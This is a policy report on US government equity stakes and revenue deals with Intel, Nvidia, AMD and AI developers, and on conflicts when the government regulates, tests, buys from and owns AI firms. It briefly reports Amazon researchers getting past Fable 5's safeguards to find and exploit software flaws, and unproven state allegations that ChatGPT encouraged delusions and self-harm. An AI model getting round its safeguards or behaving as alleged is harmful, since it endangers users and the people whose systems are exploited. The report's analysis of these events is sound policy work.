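*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the June and November prices, and *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the December price. The values include the escrowed shares, so they overstate what the government holds outright.

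The investment has done very well by any normal standard. On 2 July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." That was more than the paper gain even at the record share price, and the government could not have collected it because the contract barred Commerce from selling any shares until late August 2026, a year after the deal closed. Since then Commerce has been able to sell only through large public offerings, which would probably push the price down.

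Court documents have since shown how officials obtained the stake. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes the documents, which WIRED first reported, from a lawsuit by Intel shareholder Richard Paisner. According to Intel's notes of a call, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." He accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how the administration's goodwill could help it, for example in winning customers. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors approved a deal two days later.

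Paisner alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion." Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be partly true, since a board can negotiate better terms on an offer it feels unable to refuse. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to WIRED. Paisner filed the case in Delaware's federal court in April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), and a judge is due to hear it on 10 December. Intel had warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable."

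### A cut of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

Also in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 AI chips in China. In April, the administration had stopped the companies from selling these chips there without a licence. Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% and that Jensen Huang had negotiated it down.

The arrangement had little paperwork. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). An official at the Commerce bureau that issues export licences told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the payment did not appear in the licences either.

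In December 2025 Trump offered a different deal for the H200, which Tom's Hardware put at roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Tom's Hardware said officials would collect the money when the chips entered the United States for a security review before re-export. Nvidia's manufacturers make most of these chips in Taiwan, so bringing them through the United States let the government tax them as imports. A 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips followed in January 2026.

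Neither charge seems to have raised much, and the government has apparently published no total. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, which would have produced about $58 million at the full 15%. These are estimates of what the companies might have owed and do not show that either company paid.

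The H200 did no better at first, partly because China also restricted purchases. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received limited deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

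On 17 November, a day after new US export rules came out, Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Huang has since returned and still favours selling older chips abroad, so the sales could resume.

The main legal objection is that the government may not sell export licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. A defender of the 15% could say it was a charge on later sales, not on processing an application, but that distinction is weak if officials would not have issued the licence without a promise to pay. The constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, though it is less clear that this covers chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

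The tariff is easier to defend, because presidents have wide powers to tax imports on national security grounds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the 25% without breaking the ban on licence fees. But courts sometimes judge a charge by its effect rather than its name. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour fee on exports because it was really a tax. The chip tariff exempts most domestic uses, so a challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected when the chips enter the country. The companies with the best grounds to sue also want the licences, which is partly why the question could stay unanswered for years.

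The argument against the 15% deal is stronger than the argument for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other sensitive technologies, and its appeal is that the public gets something when a company profits from a government permission. But Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, said it signalled that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee." If a chip would strengthen China's military, a payment to the Treasury does not make it less dangerous, and if the chip is harmless, the company should not need to pay. A revenue share also brings in money only when officials approve a sale, which gives them an incentive to approve the dangerous sales they are supposed to refuse.

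### Proposals for shares in AI developers

In June 2026, Trump spoke of making the public "a partner" of the AI companies but left open what the public would own and how it would acquire it. OpenAI reportedly suggested that all the major AI companies give the government a 5% stake. In April, it had proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. Sanders wanted a 50% stake, enough to make the public the dominant owner.

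Anthropic has been more tentative. In October 2025 it published a list of economic policies it considered worth studying. The list included national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but only for cases of severe disruption, and Anthropic did not offer any of its own shares.

OpenAI's reported suggestion makes commercial sense for OpenAI. If every developer gives up the same percentage, none falls behind its rivals, and all of them gain a powerful shareholder with an interest in their success. But it would be awkward to apply because some developers are part of companies with other large businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell AI, whereas 5% of Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, would include Search and YouTube, and 5% of xAI would now include a stake in SpaceX's rocket business.

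None of these proposals had become an agreement by early December 2026, and Congress had not passed a law to carry one out. The proposals still lack a legal mechanism. Commerce had billions of dollars in unpaid grants to exchange for Intel shares, and its quantum computing deals of May 2026 also used grants. The large AI developers have no comparable grants awaiting payment.

The government could accept shares as a gift, but Congress would still need to pass a law deciding who managed them and whether citizens received any money. Without that law, dividends and sale proceeds would normally go into the Treasury's general funds. Buying 5% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion would cost $70 billion, which Congress would have to approve. Officials could instead ask for shares in exchange for permits, export licences or approval of a new model. This would be the quickest and worst option,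 because it repeats the problem with the chip payments and would tempt officials to create new approval requirements just so they could trade approvals for shares.

Sanders's proposed 50% stake would require a statute. Companies would probably challenge it under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Supporters could write it as a tax that companies pay in shares, but that would raise a separate constitutional dispute over whether Congress may tax wealth this way. Even a supportive Congress in 2027 would have to get the bill past Trump, who may have a much smaller partnership in mind.

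### What a rule would cost a government shareholder

If a safety rule delays a new model and investors cut the developer's valuation by a tenth, the public's loss depends on the size of its stake and the starting valuation. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in the spring of 2026 and was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion by the autumn.

| Value of the developer | 5% stake | Loss on 5% | 50% stake | Loss on 50% |
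|---|---|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $4.25 billion | $425 billion | $42.5 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $7 billion | $700 billion | $70 billion |

A Commerce secretary who managed the $7 billion in shares and also supervised CAISI, the small office that tests frontier models, would be responsible for a holding worth 700 times that office's annual budget.

That gives the government a motive, but a weaker one than it appears from the figures. Seven billion dollars is about 0.1% of annual federal spending, and no official would personally lose any of it. The loss is also only on paper unless the government wants to sell. The table includes the cost of the rule but not its benefits. A rule that prevented one serious cyberattack could save the public more than $7 billion, and might also save the developer from ruin.

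The government also has a financial interest in these companies without owning shares, because it taxes their profits. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, while a 5% shareholder has a claim on 5% of what remains, or about 4% of pre-tax profits. By this measure, corporate tax already gives the government a much bigger interest in a profitable developer than OpenAI's proposal would, and few people think this makes safety regulation impossible.

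Shares differ from taxes mainly because they have a price that everyone can watch. Trump's boast about Intel suggests that politicians care about that price even when they cannot sell. By midday on 4 December, Intel's shares had fallen $3.36, reducing the value of the government's holding by about $1.5 billion. According to International Business Times, the main cause was a report of flat revenue at OpenAI, but worries about tighter export limits after Huang's Senate testimony added to the fall. Senators had therefore helped to reduce the value of the public's stake in one chipmaker by questioning another. Nobody has shown that this affected any official's decision, and the fall in value does not show whether governments that own shares regulate more softly in practice.

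With a 50% stake, the government would have half the votes and could probably tell a developer to delay a model without passing any rule. It would also bear half the cost of the delay, and it would be responsible if the model caused harm.

Equal stakes in every developer, as OpenAI reportedly suggested, would give a government less reason to favour one over another. If it owned 5% of each, it would gain little by steering a contract from Google to OpenAI. But it would still have a reason to oppose any rule that lowered the value of all of them.

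### OpenAI and the "backstop"

The public can take on a developer's risk by guaranteeing its loans as well as by owning its shares. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for help to finance its chips, and mentioned a government "backstop," or guarantee. A guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, because lenders could expect the taxpayer to repay them if OpenAI did not.

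The reaction was hostile. Within hours, Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one from the government. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers, so others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

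Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories that would supply it. In a letter to the White House the previous month, OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Unlike a loan guarantee, a tax credit does not cost the public more if the company fails, but this one would have shifted part of the cost of OpenAI's expansion to taxpayers.

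OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years at the time, and expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion. Annualised revenue reached about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target. This slowdown is far from a collapse, but Sacks's promise would be harder to keep in a crisis, when a failing developer's debts might threaten banks, chipmakers and power companies.

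Public ownership would make the promise even harder. The law did not guarantee a rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but investors long assumed that the US government would provide one, so they lent to the companies at low interest rates. The government did rescue them in 2008, which cost more than $100 billion within a few years. Lenders would probably also expect the government to rescue an AI developer that the president calls a partner of the American public.

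### General Motors and the case for public ownership

In 2009 the Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and took 61% of the company that came out of bankruptcy. By the time it sold its last shares in December 2013, it had recovered about $39 billion. It lost roughly $11 billion, but GM survived. The Center for Automotive Research, a Michigan institute, estimated in 2013 that the rescue had saved 1.2 million jobs. That estimate depends on what would have happened without the money, and private buyers might have kept some of the factories open. Under the same rescue law, the Treasury made a profit on its investments in banks.

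The administration had promised to leave daily management to GM and mostly did, but politicians still intervened. The White House had pushed out GM's chief executive before taking the shares. In June 2009, within days of the bankruptcy filing, Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee overseeing the rescue, persuaded GM to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. A government that owned shares in AI developers could ask for bigger favours, such as building a data centre in a particular place or changing how a model answers questions about the president.

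GM is an imperfect guide to AI because the Treasury was buying into a failed company to prevent a collapse, while supporters of stakes in AI developers want the public to share in a success. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $200 for each American, so the gain from one company would be modest unless its value rose several times over. Raising corporate tax on the developers from 21% to 25% would bring in about the same share of their profits as a 5% stake, without making the government an owner. Shares have an advantage if a company becomes very valuable long before it reports taxable profits, which is quite possible in this industry. They also expose the public to falls like that of Intel, whose shares lost 60% of their value in less than five months.

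It is harder to give the public a say in the company while also protecting it from political meddling. Intel's terms limit meddling by tying the government's votes to the board, which leaves the public almost no independent say. A 50% stake would give the public a strong say, but the government of the day would exercise it. Gulf state funds already own shares in several AI developers, and an American government might reasonably want at least as much influence as a foreign one. Unlike the foreign funds, it can get that influence by passing laws.

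Supporters also hope that ownership would let officials see what developers are doing. A board seat might help, but Intel's deal did not include one, and a small shareholder learns little beyond the accounts. Regulators would learn more from a law requiring every developer to report dangerous test results.

Favouritism is the most immediate worry, given the evidence from Intel. Shapiro presented the administration's support, including with customers, as a benefit Intel would get by agreeing. If officials make the same offer to an AI developer, its competitors will have good reason to doubt that the government chooses models on their merits.

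## Regulating firms the government also buys from or part-owns

A government can treat a supplier leniently only if it has rules to enforce. As of December 2026, no US federal statute required frontier AI developers to test their models for danger or disclose the results. Most federal measures are voluntary, and the main binding duties come from state laws, some of which the White House wants to override.

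### The rules in December 2026

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Let the government examine powerful models before other outsiders get them | No | Signed 2 June 2026; officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September |
| CAISI testing agreements | Give CAISI access to new models | No | Five companies have agreed |
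| White House accord | Follow voluntary safety commitments | No | Six companies signed on 29 September |
| Export controls on named models | Get a licence before giving foreigners access | Yes | Imposed on two Anthropic models in June, lifted the same month |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Yes | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
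| Federal override of state laws | Nothing; it would cancel some state duties | Only if Congress acts or a court agrees | Draft bill and litigation |
| State suits against OpenAI | Compensation or changes, if the states win | Only if a court orders it | Florida sued in June, eight more states in October |

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon falls outside its tests unless it is also good at cyberattacks. The order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find every danger. It also notes that the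 Treasury had not specifically requested money for the vulnerability clearinghouse it must set up under the order.

CAISI's agreements are older and cover more subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, giving the centre access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of theirs, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Neither round included Meta. The first two agreements did not require anyone to publish results, and in 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its reports. In August, Congress asked why. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now holds both jobs.

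President Trump described the September accord as "tremendous self-policing," and his administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises. The government's role may shrink further. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such bodies can work, as the one for Wall Street's brokers does, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves that body's rules and can overturn its penalties.

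California's law is stricter about what developers disclose than about how dangerous their models are. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan, but it cannot block a model on the grounds that the plan is weak. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a power to block dangerous training, which neither law includes.

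The federal effort to override state AI laws has been slow. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because a president cannot repeal them. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would temporarily override some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Congress had not passed it by early December. Pillsbury also notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, so the federal government was supporting a Pentagon supplier against a state regulator. Trump's order is enough to explain that decision without any favouritism, but someone who saw only the lawsuit could not tell whether favouritism played a part.

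Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under more ordinary law, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. If the states win, they could change how OpenAI designs and advertises a consumer product, but probably not how it handles a model that can hack into a power company.

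### A model test by a government that is also a customer

The June order gives the NSA the central role in testing. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was already using the model. The table shows the steps a model goes through under the order.

| Step | Who decides | How a customer's interest could interfere | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
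| Asking for the test | The developer, which may decline | A firm that wants contracts may not feel free to decline | None shown |
| Setting the threshold | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | A low threshold gets the NSA early access to more models | None in AI; a close precedent in cryptography |
| Running the test | The NSA and other agencies, for up to 30 days | Testers may keep a useful attack method secret | None in AI |
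| Seeing the results | The government, which shares them with developers "as appropriate" | Officials may play down faults in a model they rely on | None shown, but the tests are classified |
| Choosing the first outside users | The developer and the government together | Officials may keep others out to protect their own access | Probably, with Mythos in April 2026 |
| Delaying the release | Formally the developer; in practice the Commerce Department too | Officials may hold back a model until it suits their own agencies | Partly, in June 2026 |

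The precedent for the second step involves NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output, and so read messages that relied on it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this deliberately. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, and its outside advisers told it to build enough expertise to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. The June order gives the NSA more formal power than it had then, since NIST is now only one of the bodies consulted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

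The clearest AI case predates the order. In April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reason was security, a good reason because each new user is another place from which the model could leak. The White House was also concerned about computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. A shortage can slow a model for existing users, who in this case included the NSA, but it does not make the model more dangerous. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*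 (2026).

A customer's concern seems to have influenced a regulator's decision here, but the evidence is not conclusive. The security objection might have been enough by itself, and the organisations kept out were possible defenders of hospitals and banks as well as possible sources of leaks.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, on 9 June, a week after the order. Officials had asked it to pause the release but failed to persuade it. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. An official told Axios, in *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access* (2026), that the model had to stay locked until the government's national security systems were better protected.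 Protecting those systems is a public duty as well as a convenience for the government as a customer, but the release date came to depend on how fast agencies could fix their own computers, which Anthropic could not control.

In both cases, officials held a supplier back rather than going easy on it. The administration's roles also conflicted, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month amid the dispute over Anthropic's exclusion (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). If the NSA instead passed a model that it wanted to keep using, the result would be classified.

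### Evidence from power plants, carmakers and defence contractors

Other industries have longer records than AI. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compares publicly and privately owned facilities under two American environmental laws. It covers more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and about 4,200 water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Its statistical models adjust for other differences between the facilities.

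Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones. Regulators were also more lenient with public offenders, though the gap depends on the penalty. Public plants and hospitals that broke the rules were 20% less likely to be fined, but only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. For water utilities, the gap in formal enforcement was 3%.

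Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern partly by who pays. When a regulator fines a town's water utility, the town's residents pay, and they may be the people the utility has harmed. A public manager who dislikes a rule can also appeal to politicians, who have influence over the regulator.

The study supports a worry about a 50% public stake in an AI developer much more than one about a 5% stake. If the government held 5%, private owners would still bear most of any fine, so fines would still hurt. But the comparison may understate the danger, because state agencies do most of the enforcing under these two laws and usually do not own the local plants they inspect. A Commerce Department that held shares in OpenAI and supervised its tests would have a more direct conflict of interest than those agencies.

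Studies of China, where public ownership of industry is much more common, have found similar results. *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Hua Wang and colleagues, 2003) found that state-owned factories had more bargaining power than private ones when local officials collected pollution charges, and that factories in financial trouble also had more. A developer with heavy debts and a presidential partnership might have both advantages.

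The American government's stake in General Motors offers a more direct test, but the result is less clear. In 2010, when the Treasury owned most of GM, the car safety regulator fined GM's rival Toyota nearly $49 million for handling recalls too slowly, and some of Toyota's defenders suspected favouritism. The same year, the regulator decided against a formal investigation of GM cars whose airbags had failed to open. The cause turned out to be a faulty ignition switch, which GM later linked to more than 100 deaths. The regulator had made the same decision in 2007, before the Treasury owned any GM shares. Its staff had misunderstood how the airbags worked, so incompetence rather than favouritism explains at least the first mistake and perhaps both.

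The evidence on large contractors concerns the government's dependence on firms rather than its ownership of them. In *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Valaria Vendrzyk (1999) found that after news of fraud investigations, the share prices of the hundred largest military contractors fell much less than those of smaller ones. Investors apparently expected the Pentagon to keep buying from companies it could not easily replace. Share prices reflect what investors expected, not what officials did, but investors had a financial incentive to predict correctly.

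*FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner, 2011) makes a similar argument about foreign bribery. Siemens, for example, paid American authorities $800 million over bribery in 2008, an enormous fine for the time, but remained eligible for federal contracts. The government avoided only debarment, which would also have hurt it as a customer. The US Air Force made a similar compromise more openly in 2003, when it suspended three Boeing units for misusing a competitor's documents, then granted waivers when it needed Boeing's rockets.

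This second body of research fits AI better, because a handful of developers supply the whole government. It predicts that officials will fine a developer before they stop using its model. Contrary to that prediction, the administration excluded Anthropic when the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude, so political anger can evidently outweigh dependence. The studies also describe fraud and bribery, for which the law was clear and officials had to decide how hard to enforce it. The federal government has hardly any AI law to enforce, so dependence would more likely keep officials from writing rules in the first place.

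### What a buyer can get sooner than a legislature

Government purchasing can also raise standards, as it did for American cars. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA) to set safety requirements for the cars the government bought. The GSA issued 17 the next year, covering features such as padded dashboards and impact-absorbing steering columns. Carmakers started to fit some of these features to cars sold to the public, since a separate production line for government cars made little sense. Congress passed a general car safety law in 1966, and regulators based many of the first compulsory standards on the GSA's list.

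The government could set car standards through its purchasing because it was a large customer asking for something a supplier could add to every car. An AI developer can more easily make a special version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, without changing its public product. The car standards also lasted because a separate regulator took them over and applied them to all carmakers. If the General Services Administration (GSA) had remained the only enforcer, a carmaker could have avoided the standards by giving up federal sales.

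Purchase conditions still have the advantage of being faster to introduce than laws. The White House budget office took five months to turn Trump's July 2025 order on AI purchases into a list of documents that suppliers must provide, while Congress has debated compulsory testing since 2023 without passing a law. But it is hard to identify an AI purchase condition that has made models safer for the public, partly because the leading developers already published most of those documents.

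A regulator that uses a product should also understand it better. Organisations with early access to Mythos mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses, and a few weeks of that probably teaches an agency more about the model than a written report would. Britain's way of combining the roles is more reassuring, because its intelligence agencies said they got access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the country's main testing body, which involved the testers from the start. In Washington, the NSA is both the customer and the tester, while the government's testing centre is far less prominent and has none of the NSA's secrecy powers.

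The government's closeness to its suppliers also left smaller developers with less opportunity to shape the rules. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the June order. Officials needed the company's expertise, and a rule written without it might have been useless. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy about a framework that leading companies had discussed with officials at the White House but that the public could not read.

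### Regulation by deal

Under regulation by deal, a government negotiates each firm's permission separately instead of applying a published rule, so the firm learns the requirements by negotiating. Regulators can make individual decisions without creating this problem. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs one at a time, but it publishes what a company has to prove, and a company that disagrees can appeal and eventually sue.

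On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5, letting a list of named organisations use it. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included government agencies as well as large companies, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's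 advanced AI models*.

A lack of written criteria is a sign of this kind of deal. Nobody outside the government could have worked out in advance that Fable 5 would need a licence. The June order does not define a "covered frontier model," and neither it nor any later document sets out who qualifies as a "trusted partner." In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the testing framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass and hackers could learn what to look for, but it does not apply to the rules on who may apply, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

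Different terms for similar firms are another sign. Commerce restricted Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic's cloud computing, found a way past its safeguards. The method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government restricted one company's product for something its competitors' products could also do.

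OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On the day of Lutnick's first letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sam Altman said the process was not "quite" the one OpenAI considered optimal. The two companies ended up in much the same position, and Anthropic had refused a request to pause before it received an order, so the difference in treatment may reflect their behaviour more than favouritism. The comparison mainly shows that a request is hardly voluntary when a company has just seen its rival lose a product overnight. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray had already described that order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial machinery.

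The third sign is a concession that has nothing to do with the risk. Most of Anthropic's concessions did relate to it. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also rejects more harmless programming requests. It promised government testers earlier access and staff to help them. It also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, which is related to safety but is also worth a lot of money to an agency short of chips. Nvidia's agreement to hand over part of its China revenue is a much clearer example of an unrelated concession.

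Deals can be faster and more targeted than rules. Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, whereas a formal rule usually takes a year or more, and the filter fixed a specific weakness that no general rule would have mentioned. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the unpredictability is bad for security and investors. The legal basis is also shaky. Reddie explains that export law was written for things that cross a border, while Claude stays on its servers and foreigners only send it questions. Commerce treated that access as an export. Anthropic might have challenged this in court, but it had a strong reason to negotiate because its best products would have stayed off the market during litigation. The government can keep using a legally doubtful power for a long time if every affected company prefers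 to settle.

The public also learns less from a settlement. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why Commerce, CAISI's parent department, had shut the model down. CAISI is the obvious body to explain this, but the public learned of its findings from Anthropic.

States also make deals with AI firms. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure after it agreed to conditions, such as requiring its directors to put the company's mission ahead of profit on safety and security questions. The attorneys general published the terms, so outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced a commitment from OpenAI to remain in the state, which may increase California's tax receipts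 but does not make ChatGPT safer.

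## Checking officials' private financial interests

Officials who negotiate with AI firms may own shares in them, have worked for them or hope to work for them next. If a Pentagon buyer owns Nvidia shares, for example, she has a financial interest that anyone can confirm from a disclosure form. She breaches the rules if she then helps to choose Nvidia for a contract without permission. Proving that the shares changed her decision takes further evidence, because she might have chosen Nvidia anyway.

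Such evidence is rare, but prosecutors had it against Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer who negotiated a job with Boeing while handling its contracts. She pleaded guilty in 2004 and went to prison for nine months. She also admitted agreeing to a higher price for Boeing's tanker aircraft than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to the company. No publicly known case involving a frontier AI firm has produced such evidence.

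### The rules in the order an ethics officer applies them

An ethics officer first reviews an official's financial disclosure form. Senior officials file public forms, which list assets, debts, income and past employers, with values in broad bands such as $1,001 to $15,000. Many other officials file confidential forms. The officer then compares the official's holdings with their duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* describes the main restriction, a criminal law known as section 208 (18 U.S.C. 208).

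Section 208 forbids officials to work "personally and substantially" on a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Making a recommendation or giving advice can count as such work, according to the text of the law on the government site GovInfo. The law also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer and any company with which the official is discussing a job, but not those of adult children or friends. A wilful breach carries up to five years in prison.

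A "particular matter" can be a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but it is not usually a broad debate about the economy. The ban has no minimum amount, as the government guidance in *18 U.S.C. § 208* explains, but regulations exempt small holdings. The Justice Department's Justice Management Division gives the limits as $15,000 in securities for a matter that names specific parties and $25,000 for a more general one. An official with $20,000 of Nvidia shares could therefore help write an export rule for all chipmakers but could not decide on Nvidia's own licence.

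The simplest remedy is recusal, which means handing the matter to someone else. This works for an official with one awkward shareholding, but an AI adviser could not recuse himself from AI and still do his job. Another remedy is to sell the holdings. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* explains that officials can defer capital gains tax on a required sale if they first get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics and reinvest in permitted assets. On a $9 million gain, that would postpone a federal tax bill of roughly $2 million.

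Agencies generally consider a waiver only if neither recusal nor selling the interest is reasonable. The official must disclose the interest, and the agency must find that it is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. For advisory committee members, the agency must instead certify that its need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, according to Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*.

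Congress created lighter rules for special government employees, outside experts whom an agency expects to use for no more than 130 days in any 365. FLRA's *Conflict of Interest Statues* reproduces the definition. Unlike regular officials, they can keep receiving a private salary for the time they spend on government work. Section 208 still applies to them, but they cannot get the certificate that defers tax, so selling assets can cost them more than it costs regular officials.

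The rules on jobs after government restrict lobbying more than employment. Former officials may never represent a company to the government over a specific contract they personally worked on. Senior officials are also banned from lobbying their old department for one year, and the law (text on GovInfo) extends this ban to some special government employees. These rules do not stop an official from joining an AI firm the day after leaving government and advising its lobbyists behind the scenes.

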